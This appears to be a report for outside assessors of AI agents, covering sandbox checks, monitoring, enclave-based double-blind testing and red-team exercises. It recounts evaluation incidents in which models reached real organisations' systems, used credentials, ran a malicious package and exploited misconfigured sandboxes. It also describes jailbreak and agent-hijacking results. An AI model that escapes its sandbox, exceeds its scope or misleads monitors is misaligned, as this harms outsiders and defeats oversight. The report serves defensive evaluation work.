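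How much realism an assessment needs depends on the claim. AISI was measuring the most that models could do, so real tools and websites mattered a good deal. The coding-agent claim is about whether the agent contacts anything not on its list, and the assessor can test that as well with a planted server as with a stranger's. The assessor can therefore keep the test runs closed and use the customers' logs to cover the situations those runs leave out. If a few tasks make no sense without a live website, the assessor can run them separately, with a person approving each outside request.

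### Access left open by mistake, and access given on purpose

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, had built the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and traced the incidents to six of them, the earliest from April. All were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew this until the review.

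Other setup faults made the open connection more dangerous. In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. In another, a document in the fictional company's files included an instruction for new staff to install a package that did not exist on the real public registry, so anyone could claim the name. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the hidden text. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

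OpenAI reported on 4 August that its models had internet access because of the same kind of misconfiguration at Irregular, and that a fictional target had again shared its name with a real domain. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. Meta and Google also had cases in tests that Irregular ran.

While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. Anthropic has revised its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, though it still believes that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

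AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. Most belonged to one sustained line of activity, so there were far fewer than 19 independent events. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

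AISI gave the agents an internet connection so they could fetch tools, but the connection also let them do anything else online, and AISI had not told them how they could use it. OpenAI notes that the prompt did name the networks in scope. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible by legitimate means. The open internet connected runs that should have been independent, because one agent could leave material in public for another to find. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and AISI contained it within about an hour.

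Accidental and deliberate access need different safeguards. A connection test would have exposed the mistake in Irregular's environment, but the same test at AISI would have raised no concern, because the connection was supposed to work. Deliberate access needs a written justification, limits on destinations and uses, and someone to monitor it. Even a properly closed sandbox can fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw before the Hugging Face break-in.

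### Checking the isolation before each run

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. It had resumed them by 31 August, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and the new practices add several more.

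Testers now have to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They also ask the model under test to look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. They do this under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out.

Someone who did not build the sandbox should check it, because a builder tends to test the routes they remembered to close. From inside the sandbox, the checker can look up an outside domain name, request a web page, connect directly to an IP address, try an unusual port, and try the internal address from which many cloud providers hand out credentials. Every attempt should fail. The checker then confirms that each attempt appears in the monitoring records, since an empty record could mean either that nothing tried to connect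 or that the monitor is broken.

METR points out that gVisor imitates certain dangerous-looking controls that have no effect on the real machine, so a checker should judge whether the agent reached the host, however alarming things look inside the sandbox. METR also recommends doing one small run before scaling up.

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that face a broken task often look for another way to complete it. Prompts must also state what is in and out of scope. They must phrase the limits as instructions, such as "Do not access the internet", because a statement like "you have no internet access" becomes false if the connection turns out to be open.

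This last rule could distort the coding-agent test. Customers do not normally remind the agent to stay on the list, so adding a reminder might make it more careful in the test than in normal use. In a sealed network, the assessor can reasonably keep the customers' wording, because outsiders are protected even if the agent ignores its instructions. Waiving the rule is much harder to justify once a run has live internet access.

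### Watching from outside, and stopping

Monitoring should run outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter it. Anthropic's practices require testers to track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, using a monitor that is given the exercise's scope. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs.

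Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Separate monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. The assessor should therefore also have a simple rule based on network addresses, which the model's reasoning cannot influence. Command output is a poor substitute for network records because Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default keep only the last 10 megabytes of each output stream.

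A stopping rule for the coding agent has to distinguish a test result from an emergency that requires a shutdown. If the agent contacts the planted server, the assessor can record a violation and let the run finish. If the agent tries an outside address and the boundary blocks it, that is also a violation, and the assessor should check the boundary before continuing. If any traffic gets out, the monitor cuts the network, every run in the batch stops, and a named person informs the developer. Inspect normally deletes its containers when a task ends, so the assessor needs to switch that off to preserve the evidence.

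Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It scanned recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none led to an external breach.

OpenAI's 4 August statement contains fewer finished changes. In it, the company promises to review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards, and its expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping. Irregular paused the evaluations and told OpenAI that it had added safeguards to the environment. AISI announced finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

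### Who answers for harm to outsiders

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July affected organisations that had no part in the tests. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 real systems ran a malicious package. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, four days after its review began. It had reached two of the three by the time of publication, and neither had detected anything on its own.

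Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and is working with the two organisations on repairs. That is better than blaming a supplier, but it does not commit Anthropic to compensating anyone. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The longest delay is now about seven months, because Anthropic did not find the January case until August.

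A contract between the developer and the assessor can divide the cost of an accident between them, but an injured outsider who never signed it ordinarily keeps any legal claims they have. A fair contract would make each party pay for what it controls. The assessor who builds the sandbox would pay for a leak caused by the sandbox's configuration, and the developer would pay if it had concealed a tool or connection in the product. The contract should also name one party to notify and help the outsider immediately, before the two agree on who was at fault. In Irregular's case, neither company knew that the connection was open, so waiting for them to agree might have delayed help for a long time.

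### Pre-run checklist for the coding agent

Someone who did not build the sandbox completes this list before the first run and again after any configuration change. If any answer is "no", the run is postponed.

1. The agent is the 1 March release, and its connection filter is on or off as the plan for this run requires.
2. The agent's commands run in a virtual machine with current security updates. It has no writable folder on the host and no access to Docker's controls.
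3. The configuration file actually in use gives the sandbox no route out, except to the model's interface if the product needs it.
4. Web search and other tools run by the model's provider are off. The assessor's own tools do their work inside the sandbox.
5. Test connections to outside names, numerical addresses and unusual ports all fail, and the monitor records each one.
6. Every simulated service has a name ending in ".test", and every package named in a task exists in the mirror.
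7. All passwords and keys belong to this test alone and have an expiry date. The planted password works only on the planted server.
8. Someone has completed each type of task using only the systems on its list.
9. The list of authorised systems in each task matches the machines that the assessor meant to authorise.
10. The network monitor runs on a separate machine and can tell the planted server from an outside address.
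11. In a rehearsal, the alarm cut the network, stopped the other runs, preserved the virtual machine and reached the person on duty.
12. The developer and the assessor have agreed in writing who will notify an affected outsider and who will pay first.
13. A person has read the full records of ten trial runs and found nothing unexplained.

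## Testing a private model with private questions

When an assessor tests the coding agent in a sandbox, the model usually stays on the developer's servers, which receive every task as readable text. The developer might notice that the planted machine is a build server with its password in a nearby file, and train the next version to leave such machines alone. A second assessment would then find no problem, but it wouldn't show how the agent treats other tempting machines.

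The assessor could keep the tasks secret by running the model on its own computers. This is easy when anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Commercial developers rarely agree to share them, because the weights are their product. Training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside assessor that has received a leading model's readable weights to protect a benchmark.

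Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Similarly, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when each side needs something the other wants to keep private, so that P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. For the coding agent, the first overlap includes the weights. The second includes the tasks, which the developer wants to inspect in case they are unfair or contain code that could copy the model.

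The definition also suggests a solution: reduce what each side needs from the other. The assessor can work from the model's answers alone, without its weights. The developer does not need to see the questions if it knows that the test code cannot leak the model.

Keeping the questions secret matters even when the developer is honest. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk, but a log kept by mistake can still end up in the next model's training data. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a good set of questions about attacking power stations would help an attacker.

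Both sides could give their secrets to a third party they trust. If no such party exists, they could put the model and the questions together in an enclave. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarking, describes both arrangements.

### What an enclave does

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory so the machine's operator cannot read them. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the processor in the factory. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip from a program that imitates one.

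Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The processor decrypts data only while working on it, so an operator who reads the memory directly should find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

Encryption doesn't protect the assessor's questions if the program inside the enclave copies them to an outside address, so both sides need to know exactly which program is running. To establish this, the computer measures each piece of software as it loads, which means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. The firmware measures the operating system before starting it, the operating system measures the next layer, and so on up to the application. The chip then signs the list of measurements. This signed list,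 which identifies the software the enclave is running, is called an attestation.

An assessor can't use a list of fingerprints without knowing which software each one belongs to. Reproducible builds solve this. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can compile it and compare the fingerprint with the one in the attestation. The assessor can leave this work to others, because one honest person who gets a different result is enough to expose a substitution.

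Before the assessor sends a single question, its software makes four checks:

1. The signature on the attestation leads back to the chip maker's certificate.
2. The attestation contains a random number that the assessor has just sent, so it cannot be an old one that somebody saved.
3. Every measurement matches the expected value, and the chip's own firmware is recent enough.
4. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The assessor uses this key to set up the encrypted connection, so that only the enclave it has just checked can read the questions.

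The developer makes the same checks before it sends the weights. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layer, the firmware inside the processor, so both sides have to trust Intel or AMD to supply sound firmware. Trask and colleagues point out that this layer is the same for every user of the hardware, which prevents a cloud company from altering it for one victim. They conclude that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat a properly built enclave.

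### Keeping two parties' secrets from each other

An enclave by itself protects one customer from the company that owns the computer. A double-blind test also has to protect the developer and the assessor from each other. If both can read the program in advance, they only need to check the same attestation. For example, two millionaires could find out who is richer by sending their bank balances to an enclave whose published program compares them, names the richer person and deletes everything.

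In a model test, however, the programs contain secrets too. The code that runs the model reveals its architecture, and the scoring code may show what the assessor is looking for. Each side wants to keep its own code private but should not approve the other's code without seeing it.

Trask and colleagues protect both the developer's code and the assessor's questions with redactions that software can check. A model's code consists largely of calls to public mathematical libraries such as PyTorch. A function that adds two lists of numbers reveals no trade secret and cannot send anything over a network, whereas a function that starts a server can. The two sides agree on a list of harmless functions, and the developer may redact parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts call only functions on the list. The assessor reads the rest and knows that the hidden lines cannot send its questions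 out of the enclave, without learning how the model works. The assessor can redact its scoring code under the same rule.

### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August, Google announced the first use of this method on one of its own commercial models (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Two assessors tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller Gemini model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to which Miles Brundage belongs, used prompts that no model had ever processed. These came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

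The AVERI test ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100, a graphics processor that also supports enclaves. PySyft, a program from the non-profit organisation OpenMined, managed the exchange. The paper describes the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The assessor gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
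2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real code, with redactions if it needs them, and its private material.
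6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, sees the confirmation that the redactions are harmless, and approves the run or refuses it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they chose beforehand.

The approvals let each party veto anything that uses its secrets. In the AVERI test, the institute's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so they saw more than a total score. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

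*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot of the same approach, which OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI ran in 2024 on Microsoft's cloud. No secrets were at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent moving the files, running the test and returning the result. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which no developer would accept for a commercial model.

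The 2026 pilot was a real advance because it protected material that both sides actually wanted to keep secret, but human work still slowed it down. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of the cost of computing.

The paper shows that two organisations can complete such a test, but it reports no benchmark scores and so gives no information about how safe Gemini is. It would have been particularly useful to publish the model's scores on both AILuminate's secret prompts and comparable public ones, because a large gap would have suggested that the public prompts had leaked into training.

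### How much Google could have seen

Isaac and colleagues state flatly that Google cannot see the assessor's prompts. The technical paper is more careful, and admits three weaknesses.

Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with public library functions would have taken too much engineering work. The assessors therefore could not inspect all of the code, and the checking tool could not confirm that it used only harmless functions. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them, but they are a concern because the code that runs a model handles every prompt.

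The second weakness is in the operating system inside the enclave. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But the build uses private signing keys, so outsiders can't compile the source and get the same fingerprints.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so an assessor checking whether the enclave is genuine relies partly on Google.

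These weaknesses matter more because the cloud company that owned the computers belonged to the same group as the model's developer, from whom the assessors were hiding their questions. The guarantee assumes that the cloud company will not collude with the chip maker against the user, and a cloud company usually has no interest in the user's questions. With uninspected code and Google's own verification in the chain, Google might not have needed the chip maker's help to see the questions.

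Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts. The arrangement protects well against the most common problem, in which someone trains on prompts from a server log without realising what they are. It would also make it harder for a single curious employee to snoop. It is much weaker evidence against a deliberate decision by the company to look at the prompts, and an assessor should not claim to have ruled that out. The published account is not independent, since half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation and OpenMined names Google among its early funders.

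### When the enclave itself fails

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is sceptical of enclaves even where the cloud company has no stake in the test. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) recommends them as an extra layer of defence, but judges them not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. Over about ten years, researchers have regularly found ways around the protections.

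Physical access is the most serious problem. According to ANSSI, chip makers say their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. The makers also exclude attacks through their own supply chains and do not claim to address some kinds of indirect leakage, in which an attacker infers secrets from a program's patterns of memory use. ANSSI cites hardware attacks from 2021 and 2025 that undermined the protection enclaves provide.

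An attacker who extracts the chip's keys can forge attestation reports, so none of attestation's guarantees hold. The assessor might receive a forged report that passes all four checks and send its questions to a machine whose owner can read them. The developer could lose its weights in the same way. Neither would necessarily notice, because the forged report would carry a valid signature.

Ordinary software flaws are another danger. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) stresses that attestation confirms which software is running but does not show that it has no vulnerabilities or backdoors. Chip makers have responded by publishing more of their code, including AMD's enclave firmware and Intel's modules, so outsiders can look for flaws. They also issue firmware updates, so the assessor has to check the version number.

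Cloud companies often also add their own software. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no cloud service let customers check every layer of an enclave that protects a whole virtual machine, the kind used for Gemini. The first code to run often comes from the cloud company, and customers may be unable to review or replace it.

ANSSI advises anyone who fears a hostile cloud company to move to a provider they trust or to their own physically protected machines. That advice is hard to follow in a double-blind test, because a machine owned by either party could expose the other's secrets, whether the developer's weights or the assessor's questions. A cloud that belongs to neither is the fairest choice, though the developer must then accept a third company having physical access to a machine that holds its model.

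The assessor can also limit the damage from a leak. For the coding agent, it might divide its 1,000 planted tasks into four sets of 250 and send only one set to each enclave, so that a compromised machine exposes at most 250 tasks. The assessor should also choose its own service to verify attestations.

### Adding access to the model's internals

A model's answers alone may not reveal that it is hiding an ability or that it recognises a planted server as a test. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside assessors need to examine a model's internals for such risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest this white-box access where privacy-preserving tools can support it.

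Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "glass-box" design in which the assessor's instruments run inside the enclave alongside the model's weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists what these instruments could do. The assessor could record activations, the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer, or change them and observe how the answer changes. It could also see which parts of the model handle a request and measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

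An assessor could compare the coding agent's activations when it encounters a planted server and when it encounters a real one. If they differed in a way also seen in other obvious tests, the assessor would have reason to distrust a clean result.

Every extra measurement increases the risk to the developer, because enough activations might help someone reconstruct the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore sets out a design with a standard interface that gives the assessor these signals without the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits what leaves the enclave. The design also offers three ways of dividing trust among the participants. The paper describes the underlying enclave technology as production-ready, which seems too optimistic given ANSSI's findings. Someone still has to build and test the layer that gives assessors their measurements.

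Pour Demain has tested part of the idea by running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 processors with vllm-lens, UK AISI's open-source tool for examining a model's internals. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, report that turning on the enclave's protection made the model 33.4% slower with the tool attached and 6.7% slower without it.

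The difference comes from the way the tool works. A graphics processor carries out hundreds of operations to produce each token (a word or part of one). Normally it replays a recorded sequence of them after a single instruction from the main processor. The tool has to copy values out as each layer runs, which it cannot do during a replay, so the main processor has to send every instruction separately. The enclave encrypts the link between the two processors, which adds a little time to each message.

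These percentages leave out the larger slowdown, which comes from the tool itself. In the post's detailed timings, apparently from a different model, the same work took 0.445 seconds with neither the tool nor an enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both, which is nearly five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest reducing the slowdown by giving up the recorded sequence only for the layers under examination. An assessor with eight weeks could probably tolerate the present speed for a few hundred well-chosen tasks.

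### Giving customers proof of the result

A bank that buys the coding agent does not take part in the double-blind test, so it has to trust whoever reports the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for customers to check for themselves that the model they are using went through a particular audit.

An enclave loads the encrypted model and the encrypted test, runs the test and produces a single score. It then publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement contains the score and the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, so anyone can check that the score came from that model and test without seeing the model or the questions.

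Later, the developer serves its customers from enclaves too. Each enclave computes the fingerprint of the model it has loaded and stops if that fingerprint does not match the one in the log. With every reply, the customer receives another signed statement that links the request, the reply, the model and the audit score. If the coding agent broke into a neighbour's server, the customer could use this statement to prove which model had given the command.

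The researchers built a small prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. By the paper's own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a factor of about 48. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, which compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

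| Test | What was compared | Extra time or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one H100 | Enclave on and off | Under 5%, quoted from Nvidia in 2023 and not measured in the pilot | Trask and colleagues |
| GLM-5.1, eight H200s | Enclave on and off, at normal speed | 6.7% more time | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| GLM-5.1, eight H200s | Enclave on and off, with vllm-lens attached to both | 33.4% more time | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
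| Compressed Llama 3.1, no graphics processor | Enclave and ordinary processor | 2.2 times the cost | Schnabl and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 | Compressed model in an enclave and full model on a graphics processor | About 48 times the cost | Schnabl and colleagues |

Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, but they have not built one.

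Compression creates a further difficulty. In a general-knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, and the researchers treat an audit of the compressed model as a reasonable approximation of an audit of the full one. That may be good enough for an average score, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the full model never does something, because the two versions might differ in the rare cases that matter.

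The prototype has the same weakness as Google's pilot. Amazon both makes the enclave technology and runs the cloud, so breaking the protections would not require two companies to collude. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' enclaves and letting each customer decide which to trust. This makes results harder to fake, but it also raises the risk of a leak, because one faulty enclave is enough to expose the questions or the model.

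### Is it the model that customers use?

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer has a commercial reason to submit one version of its model for assessment and sell another, since the safest version may not be the most useful. The developer could also mix up the versions by accident. Attestation does not automatically prevent either problem, because the weights may be loaded into the enclave as data after the software has started. Trask and colleagues report no fingerprint of Gemini's weights and no check that connects the tested model with the one Google's customers use, so readers have to trust Google that the two are the same.

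McCann-Sayles and Verma say that an enclave lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if the auditors get the fingerprint of those weights from another source. Attestable Audits would provide the fingerprint only if the developer also served its customers from enclaves, a far larger commitment than running a single test in an enclave.

The coding agent's fingerprint should cover the whole product: the weights, instructions, tools, permission settings and connection filter. It would then change with every update, however harmless, so the assessor would have to decide which updates call for a new test.

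A developer can also submit several versions and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. Keeping the questions secret does not stop this, so the contract should require a list of every version tested, and the report should state how many there were.

### Was it a good test?

Running a test in an enclave does not make it a better test. If every planted server has a name that gives it away, attestation will confirm only that the agent passed a test it could recognise.

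Secret questions can make mistakes in a test harder to find. Someone at the developer who saw the tasks might notice that one has no legitimate solution, or that the agent failed only because it expected a different file format. Bucknall and colleagues discuss this objection and quote Anthropic staff, who wrote in 2023 that closer collaboration would have let them help an outside evaluator, ARC, test their models more effectively. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer could instead give the assessor more information about the model, though the assessor might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. They also suggest accrediting assessors, so that an outside body vouches for the quality of tests the developer cannot see. For the coding agent, the assessor could ask an independent expert to review the secret tasks and could show the developer a few tasks that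 will not be used again.

Despite these difficulties, the questions are worth keeping secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knows them could train a model to hide an ability on those particular tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

The coding agent would also be harder to test this way than Gemini was. The AVERI test consisted of sending prompts and collecting answers, but an agent needs machines to act on. The package mirror, the code repository and the planted servers would all have to run inside enclaves that both sides had checked, because a request to an ordinary server would reveal part of the task to the server's operator.

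Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help with dangerous agents. If a model altered its own test environment, the fingerprints would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But ANSSI points out that a program can add material to an enclave's memory after start-up and the attestation will not reflect it. An agent in an enclave therefore still needs a proper sandbox around it.

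If the assessor did manage to run the planted tasks in an enclave, an honest report might describe the result like this:

The agent sent no unauthorised requests in 250 secret tasks. The attestation matched the test software that both parties had approved, and that software recorded the agent fingerprint printed in the appendix. We could not inspect part of the code that runs the model. The enclave ran in a third party's cloud. The developer states that business customers receive an agent with the same fingerprint, but we could not confirm this.

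## Running a commissioned red-team exercise

In a commissioned red-team exercise, the assessor has people try, within agreed limits, to get the agent to do things it shouldn't, such as entering a neighbour's server. Unlike the 250 secret tasks, which are fixed, these people can change each attempt based on how the agent reacted to the last one.

Companies divide up outside testing in different ways, so a reader needs to know which kind took place. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing, all separate from red-teaming. OpenAI chose a methodology review for its open-weight gpt-oss models because it had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, and few outsiders could have repeated work on that scale. In expert probing, specialists try tasks from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent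 and GPT-5, they worked through biological scenarios with a model that did not refuse requests, then scored how much it would help a novice.

OpenAI uses the word "red-teaming" only for detailed attacks on particular safeguards, which also supply data for later tests. The term can also cover an open-ended search for new risks. For example, red-teamers testing speech in GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. Testing the coding-agent claim mostly requires attacks on safeguards, because "never" includes cases where someone tricks the agent.

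### Four kinds of exercise

| Form | Suits | Cost to the developer | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert engagement | A particular safeguard, tested in confidence | Agreed fees and staff time | Private report with attacks the developer can reproduce |
| Government institute testing | Dangerous misuse, where testers may need security expertise | Mostly staff time and use of the models | Vulnerability reports, sometimes a public summary |
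| Bounty programme | A long search by many outsiders | A reward for each valid finding, and staff to sort the reports | Separate reports of uneven quality |
| Public competition | Comparing models and collecting attacks | A fixed prize pool and the running costs | Success rates and a stock of attacks for later tests |

Four private firms tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A jailbreak gets a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the firms combined human experts with automated methods and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could also read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks, and the company added protections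 against them. OpenAI's searches may have succeeded because of their access, computing power or timing. Outsiders cannot tell why, because OpenAI does not name the firms or give team sizes or hours.

In July 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the team found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, the team could control the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

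From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The exercise produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to repair the product, change how it enforced its policies and train its filters further. OpenAI does not say how many people at UK AISI took part or how many hours they worked. UK AISI says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities in total.

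In February 2025, Anthropic published results from a bounty on a prototype set of filters. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many forbidden requests without a redesign. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised the filters and opened the new version to the public for a week. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so the prototype's result did not hold for the more usable version.

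Competitions work on a larger scale. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI ran one in which participants tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Gray Swan reuses attacks from its competitions as a benchmark. OpenAI reports results for 1,810 of these attacks from 2026. It estimates that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who could adapt their attacks to Astra might succeed more often than these stored attacks did.

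### Whom to imitate, and what counts as failure

The assessor first decides which adversary the red team will imitate, because this determines what the team may know and access. Three kinds of people could cause the coding agent to break its rule. A hurried customer might set a vague task and leave a password where the agent can find it, but ordinary test tasks already cover that. An outsider with no account might be able to write to something the agent reads. A dishonest customer might want the agent to break into somebody else's network. The last two cases need a red team with different access for each, so the assessor should budget for them separately.

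Banks have a more developed way of deciding what a red team should test. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework of 2018, hired attackers test a financial firm's live systems with the authorities' involvement. The scope is based on the firm's most critical services, such as payments, and the authority has to agree to it. A threat-intelligence provider then studies who would plausibly attack the firm and how, and the attackers work from the provider's scenarios. This makes it harder for them to choose only the attacks they are best at.

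AI developers often write the scenarios themselves. OpenAI wrote the biological ones for Astra, though it asked selected outsiders for comments. For the coding agent, the assessor could ask a firm that investigates real break-ins to write the scenarios.

The definition of failure can greatly change the result of a red-team exercise. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker reports needing about 5 hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Companies have put most of their effort into preventing a few kinds of misuse, so a report that a model "withstood red-teaming" means little unless it names the category tested.

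For Astra, OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model capable enough to do the task well. This test is sensible for a dangerous capability, because an attacker gains little from a model that answers badly. It would be the wrong test for the coding agent, because an agent that enters a stranger's server out of confusion has still broken the rule.

### Who attacks

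CAISI's exercise shows why an assessor might want specialists. Its team combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents, and the attack depended on both. Individual bounty hunters might well have dismissed the two software flaws as harmless. A crowd of a few hundred strangers will try things that a small team with shared training would not, but crowds need more supervision, and a developer will hesitate to give them confidential information.

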